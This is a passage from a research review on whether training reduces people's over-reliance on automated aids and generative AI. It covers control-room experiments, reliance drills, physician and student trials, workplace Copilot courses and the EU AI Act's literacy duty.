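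The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had practised with failures made this mistake about as often as the others. They had learned to doubt the alarm and looked at the readings more often than the others while it was silent (19 clicks a minute against 14), but they did not check diagnoses any more thoroughly. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, where wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the readings more closely when the aid reported no problem.

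Bahner and colleagues consider this a sensible response, since a fault in one function is little evidence of a fault in another. They conclude that training should include failures of every function. With about eleven students in each group, the experiment might have been too small to detect a modest spillover from one function to the other.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) used the same kind of simulation in a larger experiment to test whether seeing a wrong diagnosis protects people against the next one. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half of the 88 engineering students. All of the students then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early error, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The difference was statistically significant, but it is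 based on only eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Students who experienced the early failure trusted the aid much less afterwards, and their trust took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. In the longer sessions they looked up 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, against 92% for the others. A trainer would want users to trust a good system and still check it, as these students did, but the sessions lasted two hours at most.

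Some students opened the readings without taking in what they saw, so counting clicks would have overstated how carefully they checked. Of the eleven who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes more pessimistically that automation bias, the tendency to miss what an aid misses and to follow its wrong recommendations, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The control-room results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Students who had practised with silent failures still missed some, and most followed a wrong diagnosis if they had not met one before. But practice with the right kind of failure can reduce the problem. In the later experiment, it cut the acceptance of wrong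 diagnoses from 20% to 5%.

### Debugging an AI as training

A student in the control room could settle any doubt by opening the right readings, but someone judging whether a hotel review is genuine has no such check. At Delft University of Technology, He and colleagues tried failure practice on this task with 234 online participants, who judged ten reviews, did eight practice cases and then judged ten more. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and could then change their own. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

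Three quarters of the participants did the practice cases as a debugging exercise. They said whether the AI's answer was right and corrected any highlight that seemed to misread a word, for example one that marked a neutral word as a sign of deception. Then they saw whether they had been right about the answer and which corrections they had missed. The AI's answer was right in four of the eight cases, and its highlights were helpful in four. The remaining participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

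The researchers hoped participants would learn that the AI's answers and explanations were not always reliable, and so rely on the AI more appropriately. The table shows the average results for participants who did the exercise.

| Measure | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 34% | 28% |
| RAIR (switched to right advice) | 38% | 30% |
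| RSR (kept own right answer) | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, participants relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. Before it, participants who disagreed with the AI accepted 38% of its right advice and 36% of its wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Afterwards they accepted 30% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Each set contained only two wrong answers, so the figures for wrong advice are noisy, but nothing suggests that people learned which advice to reject.

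The exercise also may not have caused the fall. He and colleagues found no significant difference in the change between all the groups, including the one that got no feedback. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on a study that the researchers had expected to take 30, so some may simply have tired.

He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad first impression. A third of the debugging participants saw its failures first, and their acceptance of correct advice fell furthest, from 43% to 29%. But they had also started higher, which left more room to fall, and the order of the cases made no significant difference to reliance. In the control room, an AI failure on the first fault made people better at catching the next one. The advice to show an AI's strengths first is plausible, but neither study establishes it.

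The error rate in the exercise may have mattered more than the order. He and colleagues chose 50% to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate the AI really was. A longer version of the paper, also called *To Err Is AI!* (2024), reports that before the exercise, participants guessed the AI had been right on about six of the previous ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. They then watched it get half of the practice cases wrong, which gave them no reason to raise their estimate, and afterwards they still guessed about six.

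### Planting errors at work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly alters some of an AI's output to contain a mistake, then checks whether the user catches it. The paper compares this with phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails.

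Hunter and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical clinic where doctors use a language model to draft replies to patients. The model would insert a small but medically important error in roughly one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tried to send the message without correcting the error, the email system would block it and she would learn of her mistake at once. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and moving to a course for people who keep failing. If many people fail, the organisation could add safeguards or, in the extreme, stop using the AI.

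Much of the proposal concerns the harm a drill could do. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills during an emergency, and in settings such as nuclear command they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, turn to unmonitored AI tools, or start rejecting good advice. To prevent this, they suggest a conversation with the user after each drill to explain its purpose.

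The simplest version of the drill doesn't distinguish people who can spot wrong advice from people who are merely cautious. Hunter and colleagues describe medical students who pass if they report every planted mistake in a model's diagnoses, but a student who reported every diagnosis as wrong would also pass. Phishing tests have the same weakness if they record only who clicked. So does airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, if supervisors count only the fake weapons that screeners miss.

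Failing a drill doesn't always mean over-reliance either. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. An experienced doctor who sends a dangerous error written by an AI probably fits the definition, because she would not have written it herself. A first-year student who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not know the right one. Designers of a drill for students would first have to find out which questions the students can answer without help.

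Planted AI errors also have to resemble real ones, which is harder to achieve than with planted weapons or scam emails. An image of a gun in a suitcase looks much like the real thing, so a screener who learns to spot one can spot the other. Hunter and colleagues show how to produce wrong medical advice by instructing GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user. Asked which heart condition causes a particular abnormal heart sound, the model named the wrong one and gave a convincing explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answers this question correctly, so a student who caught the error would have reason to doubt the model on a kind of question it handles well. An organisation could reduce this problem by planting real mistakes found in its own audits of the AI.

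Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of the idea but report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with deliberate mistakes on one or two unscored questions, followed by feedback. Comparing the two groups with AI advice would show whether the practice reduced over-reliance. A lower overall score in the third group could mean that its members had started rejecting good advice. The researchers suggest an optional fourth group that sees the deliberate mistakes but gets no feedback, to help isolate the effect of the feedback.

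One planted error changed behaviour in the control room. But medical students in a timed test have no readings to consult and must rely on their own knowledge, so they are more like the people judging hotel reviews.

### How many planted errors are too many?

A higher rate of planted errors gives people more practice and the organisation more data, but makes the AI look worse than it is. The table is for a hypothetical AI that is wrong on 2% of cases, with planted errors replacing some of its ordinary answers.

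| Share of cases with a planted error | Error rate the user meets | Average cases until a user has met three planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1 in 20 | 6.9% | 60 |
| 1 in 2 | 51% | 6 |

Users would not notice any change in the AI's reliability at Hunter and colleagues' rate of one planted error per thousand emails. But a doctor who answers 20 emails a day would face a drill only about once every 50 working days, which is too seldom to count as practice. Three drills would also be too few to assess her individually. Someone who catches only half of all errors has a one in eight chance of catching all three, while someone who catches 90% has a 27% chance of missing at least one. A clinic group could still learn about its staff as a whole. If 100 doctors each handled 1,000 emails, the group could use the resulting 100 or so drills to estimate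 the share of planted errors they catch to within about ten percentage points.

Error rates high enough for practice belong in separate sessions, where trainees know that the AI is wrong more often than usual. In Bahner and colleagues' control-room study, the aid failed on two of ten faults in training and three of fourteen in the test, so students practised with an error rate close to the one they later faced. The AI in the Delft study was wrong on half of the practice cases and a fifth of the others. This difference may help explain why practice went better in the control room, but the tasks, participants and length of training also differed. A direct test would give several groups the same task and feedback, and vary only the share of practice cases on which the AI fails.

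How much an inflated error rate matters depends on whether users can check the advice. Suppose a doctor needs one minute to check a draft, and a missed error takes her thirty minutes to fix. Considering only her own time, she should check if more than one draft in thirty (3.3%) contains an error. She would skip the check at the AI's true error rate of 2%, but make it if planted errors raised the rate she saw to 6.9%. If she also counted harm to patients, checking might be worthwhile even at 2%, so the planted errors would have led her to the right habit by giving her a mistaken error rate. Checking would add one minute per draft, and she would still send the good ones.

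The people judging hotel reviews had no similar way to check the AI's advice. If they rejected it, they had to rely on their own judgment, which was worse.

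## Does workplace training on generative AI reduce misplaced trust?

Trials have found little evidence that general courses on generative AI reduce over-reliance, and several did not measure it. In one trial, trained workers did no better than untrained workers, and perhaps worse, on a task where the AI was likely to mislead them. Such courses are a common way to prepare employees to use chatbots and assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, often for open-ended work like drafting a plan or a reply to a client. Practice with planted errors is harder to use for this kind of work because the trainer needs to know the right answers.

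### What the courses teach

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) call the skill that many courses try to teach "AI Interaction Competence". A competent user writes prompts that clearly state what she wants, filters and verifies the output instead of taking it at face value, and improves the result over several rounds.

Courses combine these elements in different proportions. One group of physicians took 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter session at the clothing company Gap. It covered Copilot's interface, capabilities and basic prompt syntax.

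Better prompting raises the accuracy of the AI's answers, while lessons on known failure modes and verification try to improve the user's discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an accountant learns to paste the relevant tax rule into her prompt, and the chatbot now gets nine answers in ten right instead of seven. She has good reason to accept its answers more often, but she is no better at finding the one that is still wrong. A lesson on known failure modes would warn her that chatbots sometimes cite rules that don't exist, and a lesson on verification would give her the habit of opening the official text before she files anything.

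### Why text is harder to teach about than labels

A classifier gives one of a few answers to one kind of question, so a trainer can collect its mistakes and describe what they have in common. A chatbot's users, however, decide what to ask it. Stringham and colleagues could work from a list of exam questions with known topics and answers, but an employer whose staff ask a chatbot about subjects as different as contracts and marketing has no such list.

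One reply can also contain many claims to judge. Suppose a chatbot drafts a memo with 30 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the memo has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. The user can't tell which claims to check just from knowing how reliable the chatbot is on memos. Checking them all at two minutes each would take an hour, which may be longer than she would need to write the memo herself. A course could teach her to pick out and check the few claims the decision depends on.

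Trainers also find it harder to give feedback on text. Farach and colleagues had pairs of trained graders score the same workplace documents, and the two scores agreed only modestly (an intraclass correlation of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). If trained graders disagree about how good a document is, a trainee can't easily learn from being told that she accepted a bad one.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that generative models increase automation bias, because their assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. But none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

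Simple labels can mislead experts badly too. The same review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the category was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. People may over-rely on labels as much as on text, but a trainer can show a radiologist which labels were wrong.

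### A short lesson for consultants

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran a trial with 758 management consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven limit of what an AI can do, since it can be good at one task and bad at another that looks no harder. Consultants given tasks that suited GPT-4 did better with it than without it.

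The others worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They used interview comments and financial data to write a memo recommending a course of action and explaining why. Human evaluators judged whether the recommendation was correct. One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to prompt it.

MIT Sloan reports that, compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 scored 13 percentage points lower and those who also had the overview scored 24 points lower. Dell'Acqua attributes the lower scores to people's tendency to "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

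The overview did not protect the consultants, but the evidence that it harmed them is weaker. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between the two kinds of task and then among the three groups, each group had about 126 people, and the 11-point gap between the consultants with and without the overview has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to a loss of more than 20 points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

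Such a lesson could plausibly do harm, because someone who has just learned to write good prompts may expect good answers. The lesson did not teach the consultants to recognise problems that GPT-4 would get wrong. The same added trust would have been useful on the tasks that suited GPT-4. Showing people an accuracy figure similarly shifts their response bias, which is how readily they accept the AI's answers overall.

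GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current system might solve the same business problem. If so, consultants would be right to follow its advice, and a course that had taught them "don't use AI for problems like this" would be out of date. The consultants' behaviour is less tied to one model. Many followed GPT-4's recommendation even though they had the data they needed to check it.

Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes that firms should train people to exercise judgment and to recognise that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning. The overview used in the trial was a different kind of training, so the trial can't show whether this kind would have worked.

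### Trained physicians and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested people with far more training, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed the 20-hour course mentioned above. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

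Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Participating physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20). The group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the group with error-free advice.

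These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the other three recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. Physicians who never opened ChatGPT could not have been misled by it, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

Physicians in the trial were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

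It also compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Part of the 14 points is help the physicians missed, and part may be harm from the wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial, gives a rough idea of the split. In it, 58 trained physicians diagnosed cases with or without a chatbot, and those without one averaged 42.6%. By the estimate above, the physicians with flawed advice in the first trial would have scored around 57% on the flawed cases. They may therefore have done no worse than they would have without a chatbot, possibly because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still list useful tests. This comparison is very loose because the two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases.

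The companion trial also found the opposite problem, too little trust. Physicians who could use the chatbot averaged 71.4%, which was 11.5 points lower than the chatbot alone. The trained physicians evidently didn't take all of its good advice, unless the scoring favoured a chatbot's thoroughness. A course that only made them more suspicious would have widened this gap.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that added decision aids to the training. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the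 ratings. The physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

| What the trial compared, all with AI-trained physicians | Physicians | Average scores | Adjusted or reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against ordinary resources only | 58 | 71.4% against 42.6% | +27.5 points |
| Advice wrong on half the cases against error-free advice | 44 | 73.3% against 84.9% | −14.0 points |
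| Advice wrong on half the cases, with ratings against without | 72 | Not given in the abstract | +7.6 points |

The gain of 7.6 points is about half the loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial, although that trial involved different physicians and a different model. The gain suggests that people who had already taken a course still lacked information about the particular case. The traffic light gave them that information, which the benchmark figure couldn't do because it was the same for every case. Because the physicians saw both together, the trial doesn't show what each contributed.

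Deliberate errors may also make this method look better than it is. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made, and other language models are likely to detect errors they wouldn't make themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, models trained on similar text may make the same ones and rate the advice highly. Lu and Yin found the same bias in people, who trusted an AI more when it agreed with them.

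### Two kinds of Copilot training at Gap

The experiment at Gap compared two courses directly. Farach and colleagues at Microsoft, which makes Copilot, ran it during a training day for 388 employees, whom they had grouped into 194 pairs.

Half of the pairs received the standard session on the interface, capabilities and prompt syntax. The other half received "partnership training", which encouraged them to treat Copilot as a thought partner rather than a search engine. The training compared Copilot to a smart intern and included guided practice in improving an answer over several prompts.

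Each employee then used Copilot to write a response to three concerns about AI at Gap: privacy, job losses and energy use. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents out of 20. The partnership group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, which was not a significant difference. A difference would have been hard to detect because 68% of all documents received full marks. Human graders were much stricter, giving an average of 11.8 to the documents they read.

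Farach and colleagues then compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77% after partnership training and 62% after the standard session. They chose this comparison after seeing how many documents had reached the maximum score. It also includes only people who handed in a document, who made up 45% of the partnership group and 63% of the standard group. If the employees who struggled were the ones who gave up, the partnership group's results would look better than they should. The researchers calculate that under the worst assumptions about who dropped out, the training could have lowered the share of perfect scores.

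Timing is another complication, because all of the standard sessions took place in the morning and all of the partnership sessions in the afternoon. Earlier in the day, the partnership group had done a harder exercise, in which each pair had to meet by video, discuss a plan aloud and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Many pairs couldn't connect. The group's drafts scored 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6 for pairs who worked as they liked, and more than a quarter of its pairs produced nothing.

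That frustrating exercise probably explains the other finding, that partnership training changed what employees believed about AI. The training group's scores on exploring and experimenting with AI rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale, while the standard group's hardly moved. But the training group had started lower, after the failed exercise. When Farach and colleagues adjusted for the starting level, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, and they conclude that the employees were probably returning to their earlier views.

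The experiment measured document quality and beliefs about AI, not reliance on wrong output. Nobody planted errors in Copilot's answers or counted the mistakes that employees let through. The grading rubric covered whether documents were complete, specific and ready for an executive to use, but not whether their statements were true. For the joint plans, naming a specific system or stakeholder earned half a point, and a made-up name might well have earned it too.

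One questionnaire measured how trustworthy Copilot felt, and the researchers counted a higher score as a sign that Copilot had been more helpful. A course that improved calibration by teaching employees to find Copilot's mistakes could lower that score and look like a failure. The smart-intern comparison might encourage checking, since a sensible manager reads an intern's work before sending it on, but the results can't show whether it did.

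### Competence that people report about themselves

Anand and Idan's measure does include checking output, which is one of the three abilities in their definition. They asked 179 people at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates who stood in for new employees, to teach themselves about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. Everyone took an exam before and after studying, and could bring one page of notes to the second.

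ChatGPT raised exam scores on average, but participants with little AI Interaction Competence gained little or even did worse than they would have without ChatGPT. This skill predicted who gained, unlike grades or prior knowledge. Anand and Idan recommend that firms give staff short training in it along with access to the tools.

The evidence for that recommendation is indirect. Participants rated their own competence in a survey before the study, so the score reflects how skilled they thought they were, not how often they checked an answer. The score also combines prompting, verifying and iterating, and verifying may not have been the part that mattered. The researchers didn't train anyone in the skill and compare the results, so people who rated themselves highly might have done better for another reason, such as having used ChatGPT to study before.

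Self-ratings can also be misleading. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, ChatGPT users who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their own scores by more. The two findings don't contradict each other, since a person can learn more from a chatbot and still overrate her results. But an employer who used self-ratings to decide who may skip a course on verification might excuse the people who need it. A better test would be to show staff a set of chatbot answers, some with known errors, and count both the errors they catch and the right answers they reject.

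The study gave some beginners a map of the essential topics and the order in which to study them, and their results varied less. But the map only covered the subject and did not explain when ChatGPT is wrong.

### When someone can see who follows the AI

A worker who knows exactly when to follow an AI may still have reasons not to. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork to sort images with AI recommendations. Workers gave a first answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They earned $10, and 30% of them would get an offer to repeat the job for twice the pay, based on a human resources specialist's judgment.

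For one group, the specialist saw only how many of a worker's final answers were right. For another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate with the same AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. If these are shares of all images, workers made about four fewer switches and gave nearly three fewer correct answers per 100 images when the specialist could see them switch, so at least six in ten of the missing switches would have corrected a mistake.

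The workers who were being watched spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Being watched also made them less willing to switch to the AI's answer, without making them better at judging when to switch. Because the AI was usually worth following, this extra caution hurt their performance.

Almog's evidence suggests that workers wanted to look confident. At the end of the job, they could choose which quality the public feedback on their profile would emphasise. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled.

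The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, with pay that depended only on picking an accurate partner, they marked people down for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a rating by slightly more than one wrong answer did. In another version of the main experiment, workers still avoided the AI even though they knew Almog had told the specialist that all of them had strong records.

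The task involved image labels rather than a chatbot, but Almog cites studies that found a similar stigma around generative AI. In one, physicians judged colleagues who relied on it to have weaker clinical skills. In another, survey respondents understated how much they used AI. Employees who hide their use can't easily discuss the AI's mistakes with a trainer or a colleague.

An employer who wants to prevent over-reliance might monitor how often staff accept the AI's suggestions. Almog's results suggest that this could lead even trained staff to reject good advice. Managers could reduce the problem by checking whether staff accepted the right suggestions, although they would need to know which ones were right. Training managers might also help, since the returning workers' ratings show that evaluators penalise reliance even when pay depends only on accuracy.

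### The legal duty in Europe

In the European Union, training staff in AI is also a legal obligation. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. It originally required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf. Providers and deployers had to consider people's knowledge, experience and training, and the setting in which the system would be used.

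The Act defined AI literacy broadly, as the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition does not mention over-reliance, and Article 4 does not prescribe a test.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that entered into force on 27 July, relaxed the duty. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee a "sufficient level" for each person. The law firm reads the article as now requiring no specific outcome.

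The European Commission had proposed replacing the obligation with voluntary measures that member states would merely encourage, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). Two committees of the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to keep the obligation, and the final text keeps it. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the member states are to support organisations, for instance with practical examples, and an AI Board is to develop recommendations and common objectives.

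An employer can probably meet the revised duty by running a reasonable course, even if no one who takes it gets better at spotting wrong output. The original wording came closer to requiring a result, but it did not define "sufficient", so a firm could have claimed that a session on prompting was enough. The AI Board could fill this gap by setting an objective that employers test staff on output with known errors.

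The Omnibus also postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems, including those in Article 14, which mentions over-reliance. Employers already have a general duty to support AI literacy.

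## Can students be taught to catch the errors of generative AI?

Students often struggle to notice a chatbot's mistakes because they use it on material they haven't learned yet. If a chatbot gives the usual dose of a drug as 500 milligrams when it is 50, a pharmacist will notice, but a first-year student will see nothing wrong. *AI In Dental Education*, an article on training dentists, argues that learners without the foundations have nothing independent to check a plausible answer against.

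A general warning gives such a student little to act on, and following it can lower her score. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and she would get 30% of any set of them right on her own. If the warning leads her to replace ten of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, with her own, she discards eight right answers, gets three of the ten questions right herself, and drops from 80 to 75. Even if she replaced exactly the 20 wrong answers, she would get six of those questions right and reach only 86. To do much better, she also needs a way to find the right answers.

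### Knowing, detecting and acting

A student may know that chatbots make mistakes but be unable to detect a particular one. She may also change how she uses a chatbot without becoming more aware of its mistakes or better at detecting them. Evaluations of teaching often treat these outcomes as one.

Many students already know that chatbots make mistakes. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 75% of respondents acknowledged that language models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust it blindly.

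In *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen describe a coursework question that asked 211 British second-year econometrics students to identify the errors in answers from ChatGPT-3.5. The students knew there were errors to find, had their course materials and were working for a mark. Only about 20% succeeded, although one sentence in the paper gives 20% as the share who failed.

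People also do badly when they have to notice errors unprompted. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, learners worked through practice problems online with a chatbot that made factual errors. They could report any problem by pressing a button under each reply. According to Stevens News, they had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error, although they could use a textbook and search engines and earn a small bonus for reporting. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work attributes such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

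Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether such a warning changes how students respond to ChatGPT's advice. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, against 15.3% for those who did not. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, with neither diagnosis plainly wrong, the trial could not show whether the warning helps students spot errors. Students also changed their diagnosis so rarely that a warning had little room to reduce the rate.

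### What misleading explanations do to novices

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, measured the harm that plausible errors do early in medical training. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to three equal groups. The students had finished their foundational courses but not started their main clinical rotations. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, another had correct AI-generated ones, and the third had misleading ones that often reached a false conclusion from accurate premises. The figures below come from Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report based on an early version of the paper that the journal had not finished editing.

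| | No explanations | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both.

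Misleading explanations clearly harmed students, but the finding that correct ones didn't help is harder to interpret. Licensing questions of this kind usually have about five options, so students without explanations did little better than guessing and had plenty of room to improve. Students given misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If students given correct explanations had followed them that often, they would have scored far above 23%. The two sets of explanations therefore probably differed in more than their accuracy. Perhaps the misleading ones argued for a particular option, while the correct ones only explained the medicine. Because chatbots normally state their answer, a novice would probably gain more from a correct chatbot than this trial suggests.

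More persuasive errors also misled more students. On the most persuasive questions, 82% of students given explanations chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of those without explanations. On less persuasive questions, the figures were 42% and 23%. Practising on obvious blunders would therefore prepare students poorly for the most damaging errors. Teng and colleagues call for teaching critical appraisal, but nobody in their trial received any, so the trial doesn't show whether such teaching would help.

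### Lessons tested on real chatbot answers

Two controlled studies taught students first and then observed how they used real chatbot output. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The taught group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other group spent about a minute on a general introduction. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles meant for pupils about five years younger, each with a real answer from ChatGPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong. Students either accepted the answer or chose one of the four other options.

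In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who were given the lesson accepted 49% of the AI's wrong answers and untaught students accepted 56%, a difference that was not significant. Taught students also accepted significantly fewer of the right answers, 63% against 81%. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was therefore 25 points without the lesson and about 14 with it. The lesson seems to have made students more cautious, but the sample is too small to say much more, since the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a text of about the same length reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

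Slower decisions weren't better either. Students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and the same was true of the right answers. Of the 69 times students rejected a wrong answer, they went on to solve the puzzle 22 times (32%), while picking one of the four remaining options at random would have given 25%. Many of these rejections seem to have come more from general suspicion than from spotting a mistake.

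Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop that included practice. Pupils learned why language models make mistakes and discussed common faults in the models' answers. Small groups then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these 76 pupils and 40 others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils weren't told that half of these prompts left out important information.

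| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for complete prompts. The workshop seems to have made pupils more selective without making them reject everything. Their d′ for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones was 0.53, against 0.28 for the other pupils, but that difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues think that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower, while workshop pupils who did the same saw no such drop.

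These pupils mostly learned to catch vagueness. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, and the study did not test whether pupils could catch a confident falsehood in reply to a good prompt. The researchers didn't read the chats. They inferred how well pupils judged the answers from the type of prompt, after confirming separately that incomplete prompts produced poor answers. The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the classes may have differed beforehand. The analysis also treated pupils in the same class as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker than average, the workshop group's scores are too high.

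### Courses without a test of detection

Most of the other teaching has not been tested this way. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that students' average rating of their own skill rose between the start and end of the course, by 1.2 points for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact) and by 1 point for verifying AI output. The paper calls verification a skills assessment, but students did not have to find an error. Clerc and colleagues' results are a reason to discount such ratings. Pupils' scores on the science problems had almost no correlation with their answers to questionnaires on generative AI (r = 0.01) or on monitoring their own thinking (r = 0.04).

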